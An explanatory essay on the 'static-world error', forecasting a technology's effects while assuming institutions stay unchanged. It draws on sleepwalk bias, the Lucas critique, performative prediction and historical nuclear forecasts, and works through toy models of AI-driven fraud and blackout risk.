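# The static-world error in AI forecasting, and scenarios in which institutions respond

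## What the static-world error is

The static-world error is to forecast the effects of a changing technology while assuming that the institutions that would react to it will stay the same. Suppose that in December 2026 an analyst writes about AI agents, programs that carry out office tasks with little supervision. The analyst expects one leading company's agents to improve until, in 2031, they can do most of what a bookkeeper or an insurance claims handler does at a computer, for a few hundred dollars a month. The analyst concludes that a third of the country's office jobs will be gone by the end of 2031 and that the company will keep most of the saved wages as profit. The forecast leaves everything else as it was in 2026. Parliament has not changed the rules on who pays for an agent's mistakes, voters think about AI as they did five years earlier, and the company's rivals are still selling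 the same agents.

The conclusion of this forecast could be wrong even if the technical half is entirely right. People who lose their jobs vote, and some of them sue. Rivals that see one company making that much money build better agents and undercut it.

"Institutions" here include governments as well as the laws, norms, markets, organisations and shared opinions that shape what people do with a technology. A response is any change in an institution caused by the technology or by forecasts about it. It may dampen the technology's effect, as a tax on agents that replace staff would, or amplify it, as a subsidy for buying them would. Some responses happen without any legislature deciding on them. The communication scholar Sun-ha Hong gives an example in *Same Old*, an essay in the magazine Real Life on how little society changes in popular visions of the future. Washing machines and refrigerators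 did not necessarily cut the hours that American women spent on housework, as the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan showed, partly because the machines often replaced paid servants and partly because expectations rose, for instance about childcare.

The response lag is the time between a development and the institutional change it causes. In co-evolution, technology changes institutions, which then change how the technology develops. In the example, parliament might respond to the job losses by requiring a human signature on every refused insurance claim, and the company might then train its agents to prepare files for signature instead of deciding claims. The agents of 2031 would then differ from the ones the analyst described. Anderson and Stoneman (2007), in *Predicting the socio-technical future (and other myths)*, contrast co-evolution with a "snooker ball model", in which a new technology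 hits society and sends it in a predictable direction. Citing historians of technology, they hold that society "co-evolves with the technology it invents".

In the same chapter, however, Anderson and Stoneman report that modern information technology had, by most measures, made little discernible difference to most of the behaviour that sociologists care about. That was in 2007, before most people owned a smartphone, but some institutions do change little for long periods. Assuming they will stay the same is an error only if they would have changed enough to matter within the forecast period.

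### Older names for the idea

"Static-world error" is a descriptive label for an older idea. It most closely resembles the "ceteris paribus fallacy" ("ceteris paribus" is Latin for "other things being equal"), which Adam Dorr described in a 2017 article, "Common Errors in Reasoning about the Future". Milojević (2020), a futures researcher who tabulated ten such errors, quotes Dorr's definition: "considering only one single aspect of change while holding 'all else equal'". Dorr also named the linear projection fallacy, which is presuming that future change will steadily extend past trends, and the arrival fallacy, which is picturing a future as a destination rather than a snapshot of an ongoing process. The analyst's forecast partly commits the arrival fallacy too, since it stops at the end of 2031 as if nobody would act in 2032.

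The ceteris paribus fallacy is broader than the static-world error. A forecaster can commit the fallacy by leaving out anything, such as a second technology or an epidemic, whereas the static-world error involves leaving out only things that would react. Milojević also credits the fallacy with simplifying complexity, which probably explains much of its persistence.

A reader can find the static-world error in a forecast without knowing what will happen. A forecast in which a third of office workers lose their jobs and nobody responds is doubtful on the day it appears. The objection that a thought about the future can't be a fallacy, because nobody can yet check it against the facts, therefore has little force here. Milojević reports this objection from an anonymous referee and, in a harsher form, from Ida Hoos, who wrote in 1977 that people who believe they have the tools to study the future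 are deluding themselves.

Popular writing tends to illustrate the static-world error with *The Jetsons*, an American cartoon that began in 1962. It follows a family in 2062 who have a flying car and a robot maid, and its makers advertised "a way of life very much like our own". George Jetson works two or three hours a week, yet he still commutes to an office and has a domineering boss. Jane Jetson is still a housewife, despite the robot. In *The Flintstone Fallacy and the Jetsons Fallacy*, Rigney uses the show to name the mistake of imagining that technology advances rapidly while social institutions stay the same. The Flintstone fallacy, named after the same studio's Stone Age family, is the reverse mistake of combining the culture of 1960s America with stone tools. Both cartoons rest on the premise that technology and culture can change independently. Rigney contrasts this with "cultural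 lag", the sociologist William Ogburn's 1922 argument that institutions trail behind new technologies but do follow them. Response lag is a narrower and more measurable version of Ogburn's idea.

Some of what the cartoonists missed was just technology. Policy Lab's *Imagining the future* (2017), a blog post from a UK government design team, notes that Jane Jetson pays with paper money and George works with pen and paper. Liebenau's *Innovation trends* (2007) gives an example closer to the static-world error. The makers of the two cartoons imagined that food would change, but not the commercial and social arrangements that came with the change, such as takeaways and meals at shopping malls.

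Professionals make the Flintstone mistake too. Dorr (2016), in *Technology blindness and temporal imprecision*, searched 1,287 articles published from 2010 to 2014 in three urban and regional planning journals and found no mention of self-driving cars. The planners were writing about the long term as if cars would stay the same. Dorr expected self-driving cars to begin radically transforming cities in the early 2020s, but that period has passed and the shape of cities has not changed much.

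The most familiar name for the error among people who write about AI risk is "sleepwalk bias". Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, defines it as the tendency to underestimate how far people will act to avoid bad outcomes, so that forecasters "postulate that people will sleepwalk into a disaster". The term covers only failures to foresee protective action, and the bias always makes forecasts too pessimistic. An analyst who fails to foresee a subsidy, or a rival joining the race, makes a static-world error but does not show sleepwalk bias.

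It is unclear how common the static-world error is. Schubert gives examples of disasters that people predicted and then averted. A commenter replied with cases such as 1914 and 2008, in which people trusted that somebody would act and nobody did in time. Schubert asked whether these were errors of prediction, since a failure to prevent a disaster doesn't show that anyone had forecast its prevention. That objection is fair, but it doesn't show how common the error is. Another commenter noted that this would require a representative sample of past predictions and warnings, which is hard to gather.

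### Conditional projections

A conditional projection is a statement of what would follow if named things stayed the same, not a forecast that they will. Such projections are legitimate, and the US Congressional Budget Office publishes them regularly. CBO (2026) projects a federal deficit of $1.9 trillion in fiscal year 2026 and federal debt rising to 120 percent of GDP in 2036, if the laws on taxes and spending generally remain unchanged. Its economic forecast reflects trade policy as of November 20, 2025 and laws as of December 3, 2025, and its budget projections include the effects of laws in place on January 14, 2026. A legislator can use the projections to see what would follow from leaving the laws unchanged. A commentator who repeats the 120 percent figure as a prediction, without the condition, makes the static-world error.

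People constantly confuse warnings about catastrophe with predictions. Schubert defines a prediction as what the speaker would bet on and a warning as what the speaker thinks will happen unless people take appropriate action, and observes that people often move between the two without noticing. As a remedy, *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, an essay that builds on Schubert's, recommends publishing two estimates, one that assumes society does not respond and another that allows for countermeasures.

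The essay also suggests that expert estimates of AI risk may vary so widely because some experts silently assume strict regulation and heavy spending on safety, while others assume neither. No survey supports this conjecture yet, but it would be easy to test by asking the same experts for estimates under the same stated conditions. If the spread hardly narrowed, that would show that they disagree about the technology.

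### Three variants

The plainest variant assumes that institutions won't change. Examples are the analyst's parliament and voters, and the office in The Jetsons. Readers can usually spot this variant because statutes and opinion polls have dates on them.

The error is easier to miss when a forecaster lets one actor improve but assumes that its competitors, or those defending against it, stay the same. A forecast of AI-assisted hacking makes this mistake if it pits the attackers of 2031 against the computer defences of 2026, since the firms under attack can buy AI too. *General equilibrium thinking*, a post on a forum for people who try to do good effectively, describes the same mistake in career advice. An adviser tells thousands of readers that too few people work in some small field, which is good advice for each reader only if nobody else follows it. If enough of them do, the field soon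 has too many people. One commenter objected to the term "general equilibrium" in the title, because economists reserve it for the analysis of markets, and suggested "indirect strategic responses" instead. In another comment, Schubert mentions the social theorist Jon Elster, who thinks people generally underrate how much others will adjust to new circumstances and calls this the "younger sibling syndrome".

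In the third variant, a frozen rate of adaptation, the forecaster assumes that institutions will respond, but always at their historical speed. For example, a forecaster might find that parliament took eight years to regulate the last comparable technology, and therefore assume that AI agents will stay unregulated until 2034. The eight-year figure may be accurate, but the forecaster has no reason to think the next response will take as long.

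There are reasons to think it might not. Schubert lists circumstances that make timely action less likely:

- the trouble arrives too fast for anyone to react;
- the people who could act cannot easily observe it, or cannot tell whether it will come;
- it is visible but loses out to more immediate concerns, especially among voters;
- conflict or free-riding gets in the way;
- the problem proves technically harder than it first looked.

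Mass unemployment among office workers would be easy to see and hard for voters to ignore, so institutions would probably respond faster than average. If it happened within a few months, though, parliament might still act too late. Schubert suspects, though he says this is a guess, that people distinguish too little between such cases, so that "predicted sleepwalking has less variance than actual sleepwalking". If he is right, a forecaster who assumes the same response speed for every danger will be too gloomy about some and too hopeful about others.

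The same fault occurs in forecasts of social change. *What we got wrong*, a review of failed predictions published by the European Union's security research institute (EUISS), describes futurists who predicted the end of marriage because they extended one recent development instead of considering how several would affect each other. The fault also has an optimistic version. A commenter on Schubert's post quoted the cartoonist Scott Adams, who holds that humanity finds a way to avoid any slow-moving disaster it can see coming. Schubert did not accept this as support, because he had claimed only that forecasters tend to err towards pessimism, not that people always act in time. With Adams's rule, as with a rule that society never adapts, a forecaster decides whether the response will come in time without examining either the danger or the response.

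### A test with four questions

Four questions will find the error in most forecasts:

1. Which social facts in the forecast carry today's date?
2. Is the forecast's horizon longer than the time in which those facts usually change?
3. Would the predicted outcome itself give someone a reason to act?
4. Did the author declare the condition?

The analyst's forecast leaves liability rules, public opinion, and rivals' products and prices unchanged from December 2026. Less obviously, it also leaves bookkeepers' wages unchanged, though they might fall as agents spread, which would make bookkeepers worth keeping.

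Most of these can change a lot in five years. Most parliamentary democracies hold at least one general election in that time, and AI companies release new models several times a year, so the rivals' products would be out of date long before 2031. Court doctrine on liability may change more slowly, so the analyst could assume it stays fixed with less risk of error.

The third question is needed because a forecast with a frozen rate can pass the second. If an institution has always moved slowly, a forecast that it will keep doing so matches its history. But a third of all office workers would have a reason to press for faster action, political parties would have a reason to court them, and every other AI company would have a reason to compete for the profits. People may even act on the forecast before any jobs disappear, making it a self-defeating prediction, one that is less likely to come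 true because people heard it.

The analyst stated no condition. Adding "if law, public opinion and competition stay as they are in December 2026" would have made the forecast a conditional projection, which a minister could use to judge the consequences of doing nothing. The profit figure would still not be a good guide to 2031, because it is very unlikely that no competitor will respond for five years.

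A forecast that fails the test may be too high or too low. *General equilibrium thinking* gives an example of each from global health. When a charity spends money on a disease, a government can respond by cutting its own spending on it, so the total gain is smaller than the charity expected. Paul Farmer began treating tuberculosis when treatment was very expensive for the good it did, and his work brought the cost down. A forecast that assumed the old price would have underestimated how many patients would later be treated.

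The analyst's forecast of job losses is too high if parliament requires human signatures or customers insist on human staff, and too low if a government that fears falling behind pays firms to adopt agents. Competition can make the job-loss forecast too low and the profit forecast too high. If rivals enter the market and the price of an agent drops from a few hundred dollars a month to twenty, small firms that had never considered one will buy it, and more jobs will be lost than the analyst expected. The lower price will also eliminate much of the profit the analyst forecast for the leading company.

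## How a response changes a forecast

A small model shows how far a forecast can go wrong when it leaves out a response. Suppose criminals use AI agents to defraud bank customers, and the yearly losses double as the agents improve. If the losses in year 0 count as 1 and nobody responds, they reach 32 in year 5. Now suppose the banks do respond. The more their customers lose, the more they spend on checks, but hiring and software take time, so the checks in any year reflect the losses of some earlier year. As a formula:

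H(t) = U(t) / (1 + k × H(t − L))

Here U(t) and H(t) are the losses in year t without and with a response. The response has strength k and a lag of L years. Losses before year 0 are zero. The numbers are illustrative, and neither they nor the shape of the formula is based on fraud data. Epidemic models in which people stay at home as deaths rise work in a similar way.

If k = 1 and the lag is one year, the banks respond in year 1 to the loss of 1 in year 0, which reduces the losses in year 1 from 2 to 2 / (1 + 1) = 1. Losses are then 4 / (1 + 1) = 2 in year 2 and 8 / (1 + 2) = 2.67 in year 3. With a lag of three years, the banks do nothing until year 3, when they respond to the loss in year 0.

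| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No response | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Lag of one year | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.67 | 4.36 | 5.97 |
| Lag of three years | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5.33 | 6.4 |

The static forecast for year 5 is about five times too high with either lag, but the length of the lag can still affect when irreversible damage occurs. Suppose that losses of 4 would bankrupt the one insurer that covers the banks, and that nobody could revive it. With the one-year lag, this happens in year 4. With the three-year lag, it happens in year 2, so the static forecast, which ignores the banks completely, gets the year of the bankruptcy right despite its large error for year 5.

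A stronger response would not have saved the insurer. With k = 10 and a three-year lag, losses still reach 4 in year 2, because the banks have not yet acted, and then fall to 0.78 in year 5, which is below their starting level. For irreversible harm, then, the lag is the first thing to find out.

The harm a lag does depends on the growth rate as well as the number of years. The three-year lag was harmful because the losses had time to double three times. If the agents improved faster and the losses doubled every four months, a one-year lag would also cover three doublings. The bottom row of the table would still describe the path, with each column standing for four months, and the insurer would fail after eight months. Lags, including measured lags in AI policy, are therefore better counted in doublings of the technology's capability, assuming, as here, that the harm grows in step with it.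 A parliament that needs two years to pass a law is one doubling late for a technology that doubles every two years, but eight doublings late for one that doubles every three months, which by then is 256 times as capable.

The response in this model also never stops the growth. Once the losses are well above 1, they double about every two years on average instead of every year. This gives the banks more time, but a forecaster would still have to consider how they use it.

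Some responses amplify the harm. Suppose the same agents earn so much for the companies that make them that investors put in a lot more money, the agents improve faster, and the losses grow 2.5 times a year instead of doubling. If the banks do nothing, the losses in year 5 are about 98, roughly three times the static forecast of 32. If the banks also respond, with k = 1 and a one-year lag, the losses in year 5 are about 11, and the insurer fails in year 3. The static forecast is then too high for year 5, even though the investment has made the technology advance faster than in that forecast.

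### The Lucas critique

A forecaster who wanted realistic values for k and L would probably estimate them from past responses, such as how banks reacted to earlier kinds of fraud. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, a 1976 critique of the large economic models of the time, Robert Lucas explained why such estimates can fail when a government changes its policy.

Those models predicted the economy's next state from its present state, the government's policy and a set of fixed numbers, such as the share of extra income that people spend. Economists estimated the fixed numbers from past data. To compare policies, they changed the policy in the model and kept those numbers the same. Lucas objected that the numbers summarise people's decisions, which depend partly on what people expect the government to do. A change in policy changes those expectations, and therefore changes the numbers.

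Lucas applied this to the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In his account, a seller sees the price of her own goods rise before she knows what has happened to other prices. She can't tell whether demand for her product has grown or all prices are rising, so she assumes some of each and produces more. Suppose prices usually rise by 2 percent a year. In a year when they rise by 4 percent, sellers across the country misread the increase and output goes up. An economist studying accurate records from this period finds a consistent trade-off between inflation and output. But if the government then aims for 4 percent inflation every year, sellers come to expect it and the extra output disappears, because the trade-off depended on 4 percent being a surprise.

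These errors can be large. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated how much a tax credit for buying equipment would raise investment, implicitly assuming that firms expected the credit to last. Firms that expect it to end soon will hurry to buy. For a credit that is typically off for five years and then on for one, Lucas calculated an effect about 4.5 times as large as the Hall–Jorgenson method would give. In the extreme case of a credit that governments offer often but always withdraw quickly, the ratio was about 7. Lucas expected the 4.5 to shrink somewhat under more realistic assumptions about how fast firms can invest, but still thought the true stimulus could be several times the earlier estimate.

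A forecast about AI agents can fail in the same way. Suppose a study finds that, between 2024 and 2026, each halving of an agent's price doubled the number of firms that bought one. Those firms bought under the liability rules of those years. If parliament makes firms pay for their agents' mistakes, some will not want an agent at any price, and the relation the study found will no longer hold. The relation may fail even before the law passes, because firms that expect the law may delay buying.

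Lucas praised the economic models' short-term forecasts, which were good partly because forecasters kept adjusting the models to recent errors. He thought his criticism mattered only occasionally for such forecasts, but he denied that success over a few quarters showed that a model could compare policies. The same caution applies to AI forecasters who have a good record on questions that resolve within months.

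Lucas did think economists could forecast how people would respond to a policy that followed a settled rule everyone understood. But he thought the 1962 investment tax credit was difficult, perhaps impossible, to assess accurately, because it was new and nobody could say what rule firms had thought the government was following. Most AI laws are new in the same sense, so responses to them are likely to be hard to forecast too. How far people's behaviour shifts also has to be established from evidence in each case, and some Keynesian economists doubted that such shifts explained why unemployment and inflation rose together in the 1970s.

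Lucas's method let citizens respond to the government, but the government's choice of policy came from outside the model. Herschel Grossman reports in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* that Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon had shown that Lucas's own objection applied to this method. Grossman's remedy was to model policy as a choice too. A government facing mass layoffs does not pick its policy at random, so a forecast of the layoffs is only a conditional projection unless it includes some account of what the government would then want to do.

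### Predictions that change the outcome

People also respond to forecasts. Suppose a respected institute announces every January the probability that an AI-assisted cyberattack will black out a major city that year. Electricity companies spend more on security when the figure is high. If the institute announces p, the true probability becomes 0.6 − 0.5p.

Without any announced danger, the true probability is 0.6. It falls by half of whatever probability the institute announces, because the companies act on the announcement. If the institute announces 0.6, the true probability falls to 0.3. If it announces 0.3, the companies spend less and the true probability is 0.45. Only an announcement of 0.4 is accurate, because 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. A prediction that is still correct after people have reacted to it is called a fixed point. Reassuring predictions can also make themselves wrong, as Schubert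 notes in an essay on sleepwalk bias. Here, if the institute announced 0.1, the true probability would be 0.55.

An institute that kept correcting its forecast would move through 0.6, 0.3, 0.45, 0.375 and so on, and converge on 0.4. Repeated correction doesn't always converge. If the true probability were 1 − p whenever the institute published p, an institute that started at 0.3 would alternate between 0.3 and 0.7 forever, even though a forecast of 0.5 would be accurate.

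Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public predictions were generally impossible because a published prediction can negate itself, as Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. Two papers from 1954 answered this argument. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which can. They studied a commodity market in which a published forecast affects suppliers' expectations, and those expectations affect the price. Herbert Simon's paper dealt with election polls that change how people vote.

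Both papers proved that an accurate public prediction exists under two conditions. The outcome has to stay within limits, as a share of the vote does, and it has to depend continuously on the prediction, so that a small change in the prediction never makes the outcome jump.

Simon's argument can be shown with a drawing, as *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of later work, explains. In a square, the prediction runs from 0 to 1 along the bottom and the outcome from 0 to 1 up the side. A curve starts on the left edge, at the outcome that would follow a prediction of 0, and ends on the right edge, at the outcome that would follow a prediction of 1. The diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right contains every point where prediction and outcome are equal. Any unbroken curve that stays inside the square and never doubles back must meet this diagonal somewhere. The general proof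 uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also covers many predictions made at once.

### Limits of the 1954 results

*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) points out that the two papers showed only that an accurate public prediction was possible, and that a forecaster still has to find it. Grunberg and Modigliani were therefore optimistic in concluding that the main difficulties of predicting social events are those of predicting them privately.

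Palacio-Vera notes in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023) that this requires knowing the whole reaction, including how much people will believe the forecast. If the institute thinks the electricity companies react half as strongly as they really do, it will announce 0.48, and the true probability will be 0.36.

Palacio-Vera's own model is more encouraging in some cases. In it, "hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a road they expect to be jammed. "Trackers" do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. Everyone learns from past errors. If there are enough hermits, a correct public prediction is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how much people believe it. If everyone is a tracker, the prediction's success depends on the forecaster's credibility, and a prediction that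 people fully believe can bring about an outcome that would not have happened otherwise. AI companies that speed up because they expect, based on a forecast, that their rivals will speed up are behaving like trackers, so the forecast is part of an amplifying response.

The continuity condition has drawn the most criticism. John Barrow, then at the University of Sussex, wrote in a 1998 letter to a British higher-education newspaper that Brouwer's theorem cannot apply to discrete things such as choices. A comment on *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests a partial answer. A forecaster who has to name the winner of an election may have no correct answer to give, but a forecaster who announces a number, such as a probability, usually has one, because numbers can change smoothly. The commenter treats exceptions as rare oddities, such as a friend who runs a half-marathon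 at whatever pace will prove the forecast of his time wrong.

Institutions may produce such exceptions more often than friends do, since laws and emergency plans often contain thresholds. Suppose the government takes over grid security whenever the institute's figure reaches 0.5. The true probability is 0.6 if the institute announces anything lower and 0.2 if it announces 0.5 or more, so no announcement is accurate. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance*, the sociologist Richard Henshel thought the 1954 results would rarely apply because continuous reactions are so unlike real social life. That seems too strong for quantities like prices or vote shares, where many people react a little, but it is a fair worry when one government makes one decision. Accurate forecasts can also be impossible without a deliberate threshold. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*,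 found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

Perdomo avoids the need for the continuity condition by letting the forecaster choose announcements partly at random. In the threshold example, the institute could announce 0.49 in about three years out of four and 0.5 in the rest. The true probability would then average about 0.5, close to what the institute had announced. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can learn such a rule from experience, without knowing how people will react. But the method needs many trials, because the error shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of their number. It could work for hospital patients, whose risk scores affect their treatment, but hardly for a catastrophe that can happen only once.

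A prediction that influences its own outcome can be accurate and still be poor. Suppose the probability of a blackout always became whatever the institute announced. Announcements of 0.5 and 0 would both be accurate, but the first would leave people uncertain whether a blackout would happen, while the second would prevent it. Perdomo shows more generally that predictions can match outcomes on average and still explain none of the variation in them.

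Paying forecasters for accuracy does not solve this either. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe, provided the forecast does not affect the event. If it does, they can also gain by making the event easier to predict, as a commenter explains on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post on a forum for AI safety research. In the original blackout example, suppose the institute's penalty is the squared difference between its forecast and the result, which counts as 1 for a blackout and 0 for none. The institute minimizes its expected penalty by announcing 0.425 instead of the accurate 0.4, because the higher figure makes a blackout slightly less likely and the result therefore slightly less uncertain.

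### Warnings and sleepwalk bias

If the institute cares more about preventing blackouts than about its forecasting record, it has a reason to exaggerate the risk. Under the same formula, declaring a blackout certain would lower the true probability to 0.1, though electricity companies would probably stop listening after a few years of such forecasts.

Schubert says this mixing of warnings with predictions is one of two causes of sleepwalk bias. A warning that disaster will come if nobody acts may not move people much, because they know somebody will act. A prediction that disaster is likely, all things considered, is more alarming, which may be why people who want action tend to make predictions instead. Such statements are too pessimistic if read as forecasts. The other cause is that extending a trend takes less mental effort than working out what people will do to stop it.

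Climate scientists are a plausible example of the first cause. According to *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, they are usually more cautious in scientific papers than in the popular media, and they worry that a forecast that counted on society's efforts would weaken the concern that drives those efforts. The same question arises with AI forecasts. In Reboot's *The future is constructed, not predicted*, a conversation about the 2025 scenario AI 2027, one speaker asks why its writers, if they did not want the scenario to happen, did not draw attention to the points where people could change the outcome.

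The remedy depends on the cause. A forecaster who never considered the response has to go back and do so. One who meant the forecast as a warning only has to state the condition. The institute would then announce both figures, 0.6 if the electricity companies do nothing and 0.4 if they respond as expected.

Schubert's conditions for sleepwalking fit the model of bank fraud fairly well. Some keep people from noticing a danger or taking it seriously in time, which lengthens the lag, counted in doublings. Others, such as free-riding, reduce k by limiting what people can do once they have noticed. A commenter on Schubert's post raised the sinking of the Titanic as a counterexample, and it involved both kinds of condition. The crew failed to fill the lifeboats in the more than two and a half hours after the ship struck the iceberg, but the owners had also provided too few boats, which the crew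 could not have fixed by acting faster.

The same commenter cited Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union, which began before the war with Britain was over, although many generals had wanted to avoid a war on two fronts. Other commenters disputed the successes that the cartoonist Scott Adams had listed to support his rule about slow-moving disasters. One objected that Malthus had said only that food would run out if the population grew without limit, which is in effect a conditional projection. Another said that the Cold War was a poor example of people foreseeing a disaster and avoiding it, since the peaceful collapse of the Soviet Union had surprised almost everyone.

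A third commenter asked how many of the disasters the media had predicted were ever really coming. This is also the most damaging question for Schubert, because his argument relies on cases in which people acted and prevented a catastrophe. If there was never any danger, the forecasters were wrong about the danger but may have been right about how people would respond. To count the year 2000 computer bug as sleepwalk bias, for example, one has to show that computers would have failed badly without the repairs.

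Schubert's conclusion is modest enough that much of this does not undermine it. He allows that other considerations might outweigh the bias, and that people who study existential risk may already have corrected for it, or overcorrected. He also warns that reducing their efforts because of the bias would be dangerous.

Schubert has since said he sees an element of the bias in the debate about AI risk. His example is a 2022 story by Marius Hobbhahn in which someone uses AI to create a virus that kills about a thousand people, and the public forgets it as quickly as an oil spill. Schubert replied that people understand oil spills and don't expect one to lead to many more, whereas this harm would come from a poorly understood technology that was getting more powerful every year. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, a forum post from November 2023, supports his view and cites President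 Biden's executive order on AI, issued shortly before. It gives a 60 to 90 percent chance that before 2035 the United States will adopt safety rules with sensible requirements for detecting deception by the most powerful models.

The post also concedes that regulation can be serious and still do little good. Its example is a 1998 American copyright law that made it illegal to bypass copy protection, even for people who were not infringing copyright. In the model, a government can respond quickly and still have a k close to zero. It can also reverse its policy, which a formula with a fixed k leaves out. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

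## Past technology forecasts that left out society's response

In the bank fraud model, anyone can measure the effect of the response by repeating the calculation without it. We can't rerun history that way, but some old forecasts were detailed enough for us to separate the part of the error that came from society's reaction from ordinary mistakes about costs, demand or what people wanted.

### Kennedy's 25 nuclear powers

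In early 1963 four countries had nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. A reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still hoped for a nuclear test ban treaty after years of failed talks in Geneva. Kennedy replied that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, "unless we are successful" (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25.

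By 1975, at most seven countries had nuclear weapons. China had tested a bomb in 1964 and India in 1974, and Israel probably had weapons too. In 2026, nine countries have them, including Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and then took them apart.

People who quote Kennedy's figure of 25 as a failed prediction usually leave out its condition. He was arguing for a treaty and describing what might happen without one. His figures held two conditions constant at their 1963 state: the lack of any agreement limiting the weapons, and the apparent readiness of other governments to build them once they could.

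Governments only partly met his condition. American and Soviet negotiators were then arguing over whether to allow seven inspections a year or three, and they never agreed. The treaty that the two countries signed with Britain that August banned tests in the air, in space and under water but left underground tests legal. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, nearly every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them.

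Sources disagree about how much of the gap between seven and 15 or 20 these efforts explain. CNAS (2026), a Washington security think tank, holds that the United States and other countries have been relatively successful at preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues instead that the weapons spread slowly because most countries considered them a waste of money, effort and scientific talent. If so, Kennedy's figures would have been far too high even without any treaty, and most of the error came from misjudging what governments wanted.

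Later forecasts lend this second view some support. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, surveyed forecasts made since the start of the Cold War and found that most were too pessimistic throughout the period. Forecasters who wrote after 1970 knew about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its arrival can't have surprised them. They may have underrated it, but they may also have counted the countries able to build a bomb, which is easier than finding out which ones want to. Potter, in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*, says that many recent forecasts of a chain of new nuclear states rest on assumptions that draw little on research into why countries gave up the weapons. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, writes that American experts and policy makers have long shared one view of the nuclear past and future, the "proliferation paradigm", which limited the policies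 they could imagine.

The response still mattered in particular countries. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both relied on it for protection, to stop work that could have led to a nuclear bomb. The response therefore explains some of the forecast error, but nobody has a good way to tell whether it explains a fifth or a half.

### A thousand reactors

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, forecast that the country would have 825 to 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, according to Gielecki and Hewlett's *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*. Popular accounts often describe this as a forecast of a thousand reactors, which is a fair paraphrase because a large reactor of the time had a capacity of about one gigawatt. In 2000 the country had 104 reactors with a total capacity of 97.9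 gigawatts, according to the government's *Nuclear Energy Overview*. Even the low end of the forecast exceeded the capacity of all American power stations that year, which IAEA's *United States of America* gives as 782 gigawatts.

The AEC made this forecast during a boom. Utilities ordered an average of 23 reactors a year between 1965 and 1973, and almost all expected electricity demand to keep growing fast enough to pay for the construction. By 1974 the AEC's low forecast for 2000 was 850 gigawatts, and its successor agency cut that to 625 a year later, as Oak Ridge National Laboratory noted.

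*Consensus Forecast of U.S. Electricity Supply and Demand to the Year 2000* (Lane, 1977), from the same laboratory, estimated both how much electricity Americans would use and how much of it would come from reactors, which makes it possible to divide up the error. Lane finished the work in early 1976, so it already reflects the lower expectations. The actual total in the table is nuclear output divided by nuclear power's share of electricity, both taken from government figures.

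| | Lane's forecast for 2000 | Actual figure for 2000 | Forecast divided by actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| All electricity, billion kilowatt-hours | 6,200 | about 3,800 | 1.63 |
| Nuclear share | 67% | 19.8% | 3.39 |
| Nuclear electricity, billion kilowatt-hours | 4,160 | 754 | 5.52 |

Lane's forecast of nuclear electricity was 5.52 times too high because he overestimated electricity demand by a factor of 1.63 and the nuclear share by a factor of 3.39. Had Lane forecast demand correctly but kept the same nuclear share, the forecast would have been about 2,550 billion kilowatt-hours, still more than three times the actual amount.

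The error about demand was an economic mistake that forecasters of coal or steel could make just as easily, and it had little to do with any reaction to nuclear power. *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* (Davis, 2019) quotes officials' last report on the nuclear industry, in which they described two "entirely unexpected developments" of 1974. Consumers used less electricity because of higher bills and appeals to save energy, and inflation made it hard for utilities to raise capital. By the end of September, utilities had deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine.

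Society's response contributed to the error about the nuclear share. In July 1971 a federal court ruled in favour of opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, who had argued that the AEC should consider environmental harm other than radiation, such as the warming of nearby water. The AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, did not appeal and had the licensing procedures rewritten. Holl, Anders and Buck (1986), in *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*, call the ruling a major cause of the licensing backlog and higher costs that followed. Hearings on the emergency cooling of reactors then lasted a year and a half and made safety a national issue. Technical problems and local opposition forced the AEC to abandon a plan to store waste in Kansas salt mines. Much of this had begun by the time the AEC published its 1972 forecast, so the forecasters could have seen that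 institutions were already responding.

Society's response to nuclear power raised its costs. Montgomery and Quirk (1978), in *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, examined why the reported price of a new reactor rose from roughly $150 per kilowatt of capacity around 1970 to $560 in 1976. They distrusted the early figures because manufacturers had sold 13 plants at fixed prices, mostly for less than they cost to build. But even from 1972, when the average was $217, costs multiplied by 2.6 in four years. They concluded that the increases came mainly from bottlenecks among builders, suppliers and regulators before 1970, and after that mainly from changes that opponents had won in the licensing process, including environmental reviews and stricter safety standards. They based this conclusion on the history because they thought the data too poor to estimate each cause statistically.

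The nuclear boom ended before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which is a popular explanation for its end. American utilities finished none of the reactors they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and in 1975 and 1976 they cancelled nine more reactors than they ordered.

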